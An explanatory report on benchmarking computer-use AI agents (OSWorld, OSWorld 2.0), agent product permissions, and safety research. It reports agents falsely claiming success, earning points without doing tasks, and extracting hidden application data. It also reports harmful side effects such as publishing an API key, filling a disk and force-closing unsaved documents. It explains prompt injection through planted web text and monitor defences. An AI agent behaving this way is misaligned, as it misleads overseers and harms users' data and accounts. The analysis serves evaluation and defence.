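Some failures are obvious, such as an agent clicking the same unresponsive button 27 times, but most attempts are harder to judge because an instruction can have several acceptable results and agents often wrongly report success. Benchmarks therefore usually inspect the computer's state after the agent stops.

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, tests agents on 369 tasks. Each task has a virtual machine in a set starting state, an instruction, and a script that checks the final state. The scripts draw on 134 checking functions. MiniWoB used the same method earlier on miniature web pages, but OSWorld applied it to a whole desktop with real programs.

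### One task from start to finish

One OSWorld instruction reads "Copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to where my cursor is located". XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, explains how the test prepares this task. Together with OSWorld's general procedure, that gives the following sequence:

1. The test program starts the virtual machine and puts the picture and a text document on it.
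2. It opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, with the cursor on the first line.
3. It presses the down arrow eight times, which moves the cursor to the ninth line.
4. The agent receives the instruction and a first screenshot. It might open the Insert menu, choose "Image" and pick 1.png.
5. When the agent declares that it is done, the test program does any finishing work, such as saving the open document.
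6. The test program copies the document out of the virtual machine, and a checking function compares it with a reference copy.

An agent can fail this short task with one wrong click. If it clicks in the text before inserting the picture, the cursor moves, and the agent may no longer be able to tell which line the user meant.

The test itself can also go wrong. If LibreOffice Writer is still loading when the test program presses the down arrow, the cursor stays on the first line. An agent that follows the instruction exactly will then put the picture in the wrong place and fail. This could happen because LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time on some of XLANG Lab's cloud machines. The lab describes "seemingly absurd" situations in which scores depended on the test computer's speed.

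### Repairing OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the OSWorld tasks before releasing them, but by July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and others had pointed out about 300 problems. Around ten people worked for about two months to fix them, producing OSWorld-Verified.

Many of the problems came from websites that had changed. One task asked for a file that speedtest.net no longer offered, and other sites identified the agent as a robot and blocked it. Some instructions were ambiguous. If a user asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable, it's unclear whether the task is already done or impossible.

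Other checks rejected correct work. In one task, agents had to double-space a document's first two paragraphs, which were separated by an empty line. Some agents also changed the spacing of the empty line and others didn't, but only one of these results matched the reference copy. The repaired check accepts both. XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks rather than the instructions, to keep new scores roughly comparable with old ones.

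### From 12% to 86%

In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by a company that makes its own agent, shows how quickly models improved after that. The later rows below are for single models without a special scaffold or the ability to act through code:

| Date | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed |
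|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

The highest score on the full list is 90.2%, from a scaffold called Intelligence-Indeed Agent that can also run code.

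These figures are well above the human score of 72.36%, but the comparison is unfair to people. The human score comes from the original tasks, and XLANG Lab was still using it after repairing them. Some people probably lost points to faulty checks that the lab later fixed for agents.

OSWorld also tests a fairly narrow range of work. Its median task takes a person about two minutes, and its tasks involve 1.35 programs on average. They run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux environments. Such a score would be weak evidence that the model could use an accounting package on Windows or finish a job that takes a person all afternoon.

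The tasks have also been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on them or on close imitations, and an agent with internet access could look up the answers during the test. Epoch AI rates the risk of such contamination as medium.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when leading models were already scoring 79 to 83% on the original tasks. The new benchmark has only 108 tasks, but the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original.

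Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They studied tutorials and manuals for a program, tried it out, and based their drafts on online discussions and their own work. The lab also had a language model propose tasks, but many of these strung together unrelated operations or left easy ways to cheat, so the lab used them only for ideas.

The lab built 31 websites of its own, including an email service, a bank and a visa portal, to avoid the problems that live websites had caused. The names, dates and amounts on these sites are consistent, as they would be for a real person. As in the expense claim, new messages can arrive partway through a task, and a simulated user can answer the agent's questions.

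Tasks average 27.25 checkpoints. The script applies them to the final state, so an agent can do the steps in any order. Ordinary code does most of the checking, but a language model judges things like whether an email suits the occasion. Those judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

Two people completed every task to make sure it was possible. The lab then ran strong agents on the tasks and looked for ways to earn points without completing them. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the script checks only which places the route passes through, an agent could submit a driving route and get full marks.

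### Completion and partial scores

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of that checkpoint, with the weights for each task adding up to 1. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad \text{completion rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j c_{ij}$$

A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so the completion rate can be far below the partial score. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent passed each one independently with a probability of 95%, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only $0.95^{27}$, or about 25%, of the tasks. In practice, failures cluster in certain tasks, which makes the gap smaller.

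These are the June 2026 results, with the cost of running each model at a limit of 500 steps. The last column divides the cost of an attempt by the completion rate, a measure that Dong and colleagues recommend:

| Model | Completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
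| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | $269 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | $136 |

The first three models could take several actions per turn. Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate, but its cost per completed task was nearly twice that of Opus 4.7. At these prices, paying a person would often have been cheaper. MiniMax M3 appears cheap, but someone would have to read through about 20 attempts to find the one that worked.

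Whether the completion rate or the partial score matters more depends on the job. On the tasks that Opus 4.8 did not complete, its average partial score was about 43%. A user could build on a slide show that is 43% finished, but a visa application in that state is of little use. Epoch AI uses the completion rate in its chart of OSWorld 2.0, while OpenAI and Anthropic give the partial score in the launch tables for their latest models.

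### Scores since June

The scores rose quickly over the following months, but the test also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results on the August release of OSWorld 2.0 with some further corrections that Anthropic had reported to XLANG Lab. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from the same month, uses the August release without those corrections, and only the tasks that work without an internet connection (the "offline set"). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* uses the offline set of a later version, OSWorld 2.1.

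| Model | Version of the test | Completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | August release with Anthropic's corrections | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release with Anthropic's corrections | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August release, offline set | Not given | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline set | Not given | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline set | Not given | 79.5% |
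| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline set | Not given | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline set | Not given | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline set | Not given | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline set | Not given | 89.3% |

Opus 5 scored 75.4% on one version of the test and 70.2% on another. That 5.2-point difference is twice the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's comparison. When the test moved to version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 6.9 points and Fable 5.1's by 5.6, although neither model had changed. So part of the rise from 54.8% in June to 89.3% in November comes from changes to the test.

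Much of the gain is real, however. Fable 5.2 scored 5.8 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the same version of the benchmark. The partial score doesn't show how many tasks Fable 5.2 finished. The completion rate can't be higher than the partial score, but it can be much lower. Fable 5.1, for example, completed 41.7% of tasks with a partial score of 77.9%.

Leaderboards can hide these differences. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranks Fable 5.1 (77.9%) directly above GPT-6 Astra (72.6%), although the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. When Anthropic later listed both models on version 2.1, Fable 5.1 still led, but by 4.0 points instead of 5.3.

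### Wrong verdicts

Even a repaired test gives some wrong results. Before Dong and colleagues sorted failures by cause in July 2026, they checked whether all 150 attempts had really failed. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each judged every attempt from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all the ones the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures checked | Correct work marked as failed | Broken tasks |
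|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Web tasks | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Office software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Questions answered on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 |

In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 22%. One broken OSWorld task was about the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent searching for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a captcha from the next. WorkArena did best, probably because its scripts look up exact records in a database, which leaves little room for alternative answers.

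These errors make agents look worse than they are. If $S$ is the reported completion rate and $f$ is the share of failures that were really successes, the corrected rate is

$$S' = S + f(1-S)$$

For OSWorld, $f$ was 8/57, or 14%, so a reported score of 80% becomes $0.80 + 0.14 \times 0.20$, or about 83%. Sampling error in $f$ gives a range of roughly 81.5% to 85%.

The 14% may be too low for the newest agents. As agents improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but an overly strict check still rejects the same correct work. These wrong rejections would make up a growing share of recorded failures.

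### Successes that nobody has checked

The correction assumes that every recorded success was real. Dong and colleagues could not test this, because they sampled only failures. If $g$ is the share of recorded successes that were really failures, the full formula is

$$S' = S(1-g) + f(1-S)$$

At a reported 80%, it takes only a small $g$ to cancel the whole correction:

$$0.80\,g = 0.14 \times 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = 3.5\%$$

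At 86%, a false-success rate of 2.3% would be enough, so the audit doesn't show whether OSWorld scores are too low or too high overall.

False successes are harder to find than false failures. When a script wrongly rejects an attempt, a reviewer can see the finished work in the screenshots. When it wrongly accepts one, everything it checked is in order, so the reviewer has to think of something it didn't check. For example, the agent may have filled in the right cell but damaged another sheet, or caused harm outside the task. Developers also have more reason to complain about points their agent lost than about points it didn't deserve. XLANG Lab found that most people who discovered a fault in OSWorld had little motivation to report it.

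### Letting people vote

Users can also judge the work. In Computer Agent Arena, a person sets a task, watches two unnamed agents attempt it and votes for the better one. XLANG Lab added links to the arena's scores when it updated the OSWorld leaderboard in 2025.

Having users vote between agents avoids two weaknesses of scripted tests. Users bring tasks that the benchmark's designers never thought of, and they can accept a good result that matches no reference copy. But a vote only ranks one agent above another, so the winner may also have failed the task. Voters are also likely to miss a wrong figure on a page they have no reason to open.

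Agents can rank differently on preference than on correctness. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, scores work against a list of requirements and also uses a panel of AI models, instead of people, to compare pairs of results. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 met more of the requirements than Opus 5.5 (66.1% against 61.2%), but Opus 5.5 was rated slightly higher in the paired comparisons (1800 against 1785).

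### Whether computer use is solved

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). The optimistic case for agents relies mainly on their speed and their scores on short tasks, where leading models have passed the human score.

Agents have become faster. In June 2025, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) called the best agents practically unusable because they took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes on an average OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task takes a person about 96 minutes. But the 40-minute figure includes attempts that the agent left unfinished, so giving up early would also lower it.

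In July 2026, Steelman Labs, which has a commercial interest in the question, argued that computer use was "far from solved". It cited the best completion rates on long tasks at the time, which were 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. It also cited WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that need quick reactions and good mouse control. People succeed at more than 95% of these, and models were far behind.

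The two sides mostly disagree about what to count. An agent can pass 86% of two-minute tasks and still fail most tasks that take an hour or two. The evidence available in July supported Steelman Labs's position on long tasks.

Its figures are now out of date. By September, Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, though that benchmark's pool of tasks changes over time, so the scores may not be fully comparable. People still quote the older figures. On 3 September, Snorkel AI (2026), which helped fund OSWorld 2.0, repeated the 20.6% as the best result in the original paper, two days after Anthropic published a score twice as high.

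The rapid rise also counts against Steelman Labs' stronger claim, that larger models and more computation are a dead end. Fable 5.1 took screenshots and called tools in the same kind of loop that the company wants to replace. GPT-6 Astra reached 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of pointing at small targets on screens of professional software, up from 76.9% for its predecessor. But those screens don't move, so the test doesn't measure the quick reactions that WebGames requires.

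As of late 2026, agents seem to have nearly solved short tasks in common desktop programs. Based on September's completion rates, they have not done the same for long tasks, though a partial score of 89.3% in November suggests that they are getting close to completing many of them.

### What to ask about a score

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without the benchmark's version and the number of tasks. For example, OSWorld allows developers to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. An agent that completes 300 of the other 361 tasks scores 83.1% if those eight are left out, but 81.3% if it attempts them and fails them all.

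The step limit can matter even more. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. On OSWorld 2.0, the gap between two of the models almost disappears as the limit rises:

| Partial score | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

In these runs, GPT-5.5 could take several actions per step and Opus 4.7 could take only one, which probably explains much of the difference at 150 steps.

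An agent's score also depends on which tools it had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks by itself and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a scaffold that lets it act through code. The higher score is a fair measure of Pointer Agent but not of the model alone.

The number of attempts has two meanings. Some scores let the agent try each task several times and keep the best run, which raised GPT-5's result by about seven points in the ten-run experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Other scores are averages over repeated runs, which makes them more reliable. Most entries on the OSWorld-Verified list come from a single run. If the 361 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar work, a score $p$ has a 95% margin of error of about

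$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{361}}$$

At 86%, that is 3.6 points, so Fable 5's lead of 2.6 points over Opus 5 could be luck.

A reported cost should include its date because prices change. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, but $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, so the same number of tokens costs 20% less with the newer model.

Finally, it matters who ran the test, because small choices by the tester can shift a score. On Toolathlon, a test of office tools, Anthropic's figures for two of its models were about three points higher than the public leaderboard's, because the leaderboard counted runs that had produced no output as failures. A developer's own score isn't always the higher one, though. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's own OSWorld-Verified score for Fable 5 as 85.0%, a point below the official result. Yutori also measured the 65.2%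 that it lists for its own agent, Navigator n2, on OSWorld 2.0.

To get a verified place on the OSWorld leaderboard, developers normally have to let XLANG Lab run their agent, and the lab publishes the trajectories. Outsiders can then check the verdicts, provided the trajectories include screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two judging models found only 8 attempts wrongly marked as failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

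## Giving an agent access: products, permissions and attacks

A benchmark's virtual machine can be reset after every attempt, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder there does no lasting harm. A mistake in someone's mailbox or bank account may be permanent. Companies that release computer-use agents therefore have to decide what an agent may access and when it must ask the user for permission.

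### From a developers' tool to the user's own computer

Anthropic's public beta of October 2024 was a tool for developers, who supplied the computer, usually a virtual machine or container, and chose which programs and accounts to put on it. They also largely decided whether the agent had to ask before taking an important step.

OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) explains that Operator worked in a web browser and asked the user before it finished anything with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. It also asked the user to enter login details and solve captchas. The user had to keep watching while it worked on email sites, and it refused to make banking transactions. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, had a virtual computer with a browser and a terminal, and it also asked before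 taking consequential actions.

By late 2026, agents were operating people's own computers. In October, GitHub let its Copilot assistant control desktop programs on macOS and Windows. On 19 November, Google announced the same ability for Gemini on the Mac (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that Gemini works in a background window with a live preview, and that users choose which apps it may use.

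| Product | Where it runs | What it can touch | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's beta, October 2024 | A machine the developer supplies | Whatever the developer puts there | Largely the developer's choice |
| Operator, January 2025 | A remote browser | Websites, except blocked ones | Before orders, emails and logins |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's virtual computer | Websites, files on that computer, a terminal | Before consequential actions |
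| Copilot, October 2026 | The user's Mac or Windows PC | Desktop apps the user approves | Before controlling an app |
| Gemini, November 2026 | The user's Mac | Chosen apps, local files, websites | Before sensitive operations |

The practical reason for the move is that an agent in a remote browser can't use the design program on someone's laptop or the old accounting software on an office computer.

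### What people use them for

Most published examples come from the companies themselves, so they show what the companies hope people will do. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives two from Google: adjusting the colours of a batch of photos and preparing pictures of clothes for resale sites. GitHub suggests summarising notifications or updating a presentation, and its demonstration video shows Copilot working through an expense report.

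There is much less evidence of actual use. When Google built computer use into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, it did not name any customers or disclose how many businesses used the feature, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* (June 2026). In one documented case, Schulz and colleagues had an agent fetch breast-imaging reports at a clinic, but this was a trial, and an ordinary script did the job faster and more accurately.

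OpenAI did publish a small set of trials with Operator, which give some idea of the chores it suited at launch:

| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Make a shopping list in a to-do app | 10 |
| Build a playlist of popular 1990s songs | 10 |
| Find a particular drink at a supermarket and check the details | 9 |
| Find a concert hall, with exact hours and advice to check the filters | 8 |
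| Find the same hall, with vaguer hours and no advice | 3 |
| Find an energy-efficient townhouse within a budget | 3 |
| Format text in an unfamiliar online editor | 4 |

The two concert-hall requests differ only in their wording. With ten attempts each, luck may account for part of the gap, but a user who phrases a request badly gets no warning that the agent is less likely to succeed. Mistakes in these chores also do fairly little harm. A wrong song in a playlist is easy to fix, and searching for a townhouse doesn't commit the user to buying one. The figures are almost two years old, and newer agents are far more capable.

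### A separate machine or the user's own

Running an agent on a separate machine, such as a virtual machine, limits the damage it can do to files, because a folder it ruins there leaves the user's laptop untouched. Google recommends that developers use a secure execution environment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer*. Google's developer documentation leaves building that environment to the developer.

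A virtual machine is less convenient because the user has to copy files in and out, sign in to each account again, and do without programs installed only on their own computer. It also doesn't protect against mistakes that affect things outside it. For example, the agent can still send the budget to the wrong Ana.

An agent on the user's own computer has access to everything on it, including things it doesn't need. Cross reports that Gemini can read the one-time login codes that appear in messaging apps. These codes are meant to prove that the person signing in has a particular phone or account, but an agent that can read a code and type it into a login page can pass the check without the person doing anything. The background window doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the agent's work out of the user's view and doesn't limit the agent's access to the user's data.

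Operating systems can narrow the access. Three days before Google's launch, Apple split a broad permission in a test version of macOS into two, one for accessibility functions and one for overriding the protection of the system and its apps. According to Cross, Apple had described the combined permission as "extraordinary access", and the new version also alerts users when one app controls another. But finer permissions take more work to set up, and someone who wants a chore done quickly may grant both.

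### Which accounts

The safest agent has access only to the accounts its current task requires. For the spreadsheet errand, that means one mailbox and one file. But the expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* required a mailbox, a bank account and a company's expense system, and an agent missing any one of the three could not have gathered the evidence.

OpenAI's early restrictions reduced risk but also made the agent less useful. An agent that declines banking transactions can't empty an account or pay the electricity bill. Requiring the user to watch whenever the agent is in an email account catches some errors, but it removes much of the reason for having an agent. Few people would want to watch the mailbox portion of the recorded attempt at the expense claim, which took 493 steps in total.

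An account with limited permissions is often a better compromise. A user could forward the relevant receipts to a separate mailbox, or give the agent a payment card with a low limit. An employer could let the agent prepare claims but not submit them. These limits hold even if the model makes a bad decision, whereas an instruction to be careful works only if the model follows it.

### Which actions need approval

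Copilot asks for approval before it takes control of an app, while Operator asked before particular actions. Approving a whole app is quick, but the same approval covers both opening a message and deleting the whole inbox. Approving individual actions lets the user allow one and refuse the other, but requires answering more questions.

If the agent had asked before every step of the expense claim, and the user had taken five seconds to answer each time, the answers alone would have taken

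$$493 \times 5\ \text{s} = 2{,}465\ \text{s} \approx 41\ \text{minutes}$$

Asking the user to approve each action assumes that they read each question. Someone who has approved fifty harmless clicks is likely to start pressing "Allow" out of habit, and the questions then take time without protecting much. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only before actions that can't be undone, and to show exactly what will happen, including the recipient, the amount and any attachment.

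Products also let users avoid repeated permission requests. Copilot keeps a list of apps the user has chosen to always allow, which the user can review and reset. Cross points out that the same choice in Gemini lasts beyond the task the user made it for. A permission given while sorting holiday photos may still apply weeks later, when the agent is reading a stranger's document.

What triggers a confirmation request also matters. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask, so the safeguard depended partly on the model recognising a risky step. In the guidance that Search Engine Journal quotes, Google's service can mark an action as requiring confirmation, and the developer's program should then stop and ask the user. A developer can go further and write a fixed rule into the scaffold, for example that a person must click to approve every email before it is sent. Fixed rules are cruder and will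 sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily, but they apply even when the model has misunderstood the screen.

### Records, stopping and undoing

A full record of screenshots and actions lets someone find out what went wrong. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the judging models missed many wrong verdicts when they had no screenshots, so a list of actions alone is a poor substitute. In Google's developer documentation, each action has an "intent" field in which the model gives its reason. This makes the log easier to read, but if the model misread the page, its reason will contain the same error.

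Logs reduce users' privacy. A complete record of the expense claim would contain bank charges, hotel receipts and an employee number. OpenAI had automated checkers review Operator users' interactions in real time, and used both automated detection and human reviewers to find prohibited uses. These checks have to examine what people do with the agent to catch abuse.

Users of Gemini on the Mac can pause or stop it at any time. Stopping it prevents further actions but doesn't undo completed ones, and an agent that performs several actions per turn may act faster than the person watching can follow. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, a help page for a related feature, that users may be unable to stop an unintended task if a scheduled action runs while they are offline. GitHub also lets an organisation disable Copilot's computer use for its members.

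Undoing an agent's actions is the weakest of these protections. According to Cross, Gemini backs up files during a task, but the backups expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt. A user who asks for a second task before checking the first may be unable to restore the files. Backups also can't recall a sent email or cancel a parcel that has already been dispatched.

### Honest mistakes

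These controls address mistakes by the agent, harmful requests from its user, and instructions that a third party plants where the agent will read them.

*OSWorld 2.0* checked some of its tasks for harmful side effects. In one task, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, as instructed. But it also published the project's settings file, which contained an API key, a password that lets programs use a paid or private service.

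An approval prompt would probably not have prevented this. The user had asked for the upload, so they would have approved a prompt that read "Upload this project?" The prompt would have helped only if it mentioned the key, and an agent that knew to mention the key could have left it out of the upload. An automatic scan for passwords before every upload is more promising because it doesn't depend on the agent or the user noticing anything.

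In another task, the agent had to mix audio. It noticed that the machine had only about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of files anyway. The free space fell to zero, which risked crashing the system.

When a third agent encountered an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, it repeatedly forced the program to close and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. This did no harm because it happened on a test machine, but a user might have lost a week's unsaved work.

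*OSWorld 2.0* gives no overall rate for such side effects, so these cases show that they can happen but not how often. It does report a related behavior. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents extracted hidden information from inside an application in about 14% of tasks. This is in addition to the third or so of tasks in which they went around the visible interface. Newer models have since replaced these two and may behave better.

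### Harmful requests

Here the agent works as intended, but the user asks it to do something harmful or illegal. If someone told Operator to order a gun online, for example, several of OpenAI's safeguards could stop the purchase. The model was trained to refuse many harmful or illegal tasks, and a blocklist kept the browser off many gun and drug retailers, gambling sites and adult sites. Automated checkers could also warn the user or block the activity, and a later review could detect misuse they missed.

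A blocklist reliably keeps an agent off the sites it lists but offers no protection against other sites. It also blocks legitimate tasks, such as a researcher's study of gambling advertisements. The model can refuse a wider range of harmful tasks, but only if it recognises the harm, which may not be in the request. "Reply to everyone in this list with the attached message" is an ordinary office task unless the attachment is a scam. To find out, the agent has to read the attachment and then act on what it finds, even though the instruction gives it no reason for concern.

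### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the user's request is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from someone else. For example, an agent comparing hotels might open a page where a guest review contains instructions for AI agents to do something the user never asked for. Google calls this the "primary new threat facing all agentic browsers", according to 9to5Google. It is concerned that an attacker could get an agent to make payments or send out private data, and says the instructions can appear in user reviews and embedded third-party content.

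Text on the screen can change what an agent does, and this is hard to prevent because the user's instruction and everything the agent has observed go into the same model. An ordinary program keeps its commands apart from its data, so a spreadsheet doesn't send an email when a cell contains the words "send an email". A language model has no fixed barrier between the two. Training can make it give the user's words more weight, but the on-screen text can still affect its actions.

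The agent also can't ignore all the instructions it reads. It needs to follow the expense policy that the user left open. In the purchasing task from *OSWorld 2.0*, it fails unless it acts on a manager's messages that arrive while it is working. An attacker's message may look much like the manager's, so the agent has to judge who wrote the text, whether that person has authority over the task, and whether the user would want it to comply. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* acknowledges that a model may rely on unreliable information and instructions from the screen when it can't easily evaluate the source.

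Planted text does more harm when an AI has access to other programs. It can make a chatbot give a bad answer, but an agent with a mailbox and a terminal can carry the planted instruction from one program into another. Cross reports that Google singles out code editors and developer tools as riskier apps to open to Gemini because a successful attack there could run commands or change files.

Even a low failure rate matters when attacks are repeated. If each hostile page has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an agent that meets 100 of them has a 63% chance of falling for at least one. Most users will never meet that many, but an attacker who places the same text in front of thousands of agents needs only a few to comply, and can rewrite the text until it works.

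Companies therefore add defences around the model. Operator had a second model that paused the agent if it detected suspicious content on the screen, and OpenAI said it could update that second model within hours to catch newly discovered attacks. Google's developer service can scan screenshots for injected instructions, but developers have to turn the scan on. In Chrome, Google uses a separate "User Alignment Critic" that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes.

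If the second model misses one attack in ten, independently of the first, it cuts the 1% in the example to 0.1% and the 63% to about 10%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two models with similar training may well be fooled by similar text, especially if both read the whole page. A critic that receives only the user's request and the proposed action is less exposed to the attacker's words, but it may lack the context to understand why the action makes sense. Each extra check also adds time and cost, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

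The companies' evidence for these defences is uneven. OpenAI reported that its 2025 model recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal session, but did not say how many were attempted. Google said it had trained Gemini 3.5 Flash against such attacks, but The Next Web found no published research or test results to support the claim.

### Training for capability and safety together

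Outside defences leave the agent itself unchanged. In *Beyond Task Completion* (September 2026), Kang, Yin and colleagues tried to train the model to act more safely. Their system, SCOPE, is meant to teach an agent to complete ordinary tasks, to avoid a hazard and carry on if there is a safe way to finish, and to refuse if the goal is harmful or no safe way exists.

The training tasks come in pairs. Four different language models first build an ordinary task. One writes the instruction, another sets up the files, a third writes the program that checks the result, and the last produces a correct outcome and several nearly correct ones. The task passes only if the checker gives zero to the starting state, full marks to the correct outcome and less than full marks to every nearly correct one.

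The system then adds a hazard to some of these tasks while leaving the user's goal as it was. There are five kinds: deceptive pop-ups, misleading text on the screen, imitation websites, login details that have nothing to do with the task, and malicious notes in files. A detector runs at every step, because an agent could set off the hazard and then restore everything before the end. The score for a complete attempt $\tau$ is

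$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\, r_s(\tau)$$

Here $r_c$ is the usual score for completing the task, and $r_s$ is 1 if the agent never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did. Because the two are multiplied, an agent gets no credit for completing a task if it triggered the hazard along the way, or for avoiding the hazard by doing nothing.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 2,199 successful demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 demonstrations in which the agent recognised a hazard and still finished the task, and just 81 refusals, selected by hand. They then used reinforcement learning on 961 further tasks without added hazards, so that stage rewarded the model only for capability.

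The capability figure comes from OSWorld and the safety figure from OS-BLIND, which tests agents on innocent instructions that can cause harm because of the circumstances in which the agent carries them out. The safety figure is the share of cases in which the harm did not occur.

| Model | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 41.8% | 5.0% |
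| SCOPE, after imitation | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| SCOPE, after reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 5.0% |

More capable models were not necessarily safer. Qwen3.7-Plus was the best of these models at finishing tasks, but it avoided harm in only one case in twenty. The far safer SCOPE model had learned from ordinary demonstrations supplied by Qwen3.7-Plus. Reinforcement learning then raised SCOPE's capability by 4.5 points and lowered its safety by two points, so practising ordinary tasks did not erase its caution, at least over a fairly short training run.

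The researchers also trained versions on different mixtures of demonstrations, for the same number of steps:

| Demonstrations | OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and handled hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
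| All three types | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Nearly all of the safety gain came from the 81 refusals, which made up 3% of the full collection. Kang and colleagues think the original model was able to refuse, but that training on completed tasks had never shown it when to stop. Adding more refusals didn't improve safety further and lowered capability by about five points. The demonstrations of handling hazards seem to have helped the agent stay useful, but OSWorld has roughly 360 tasks, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

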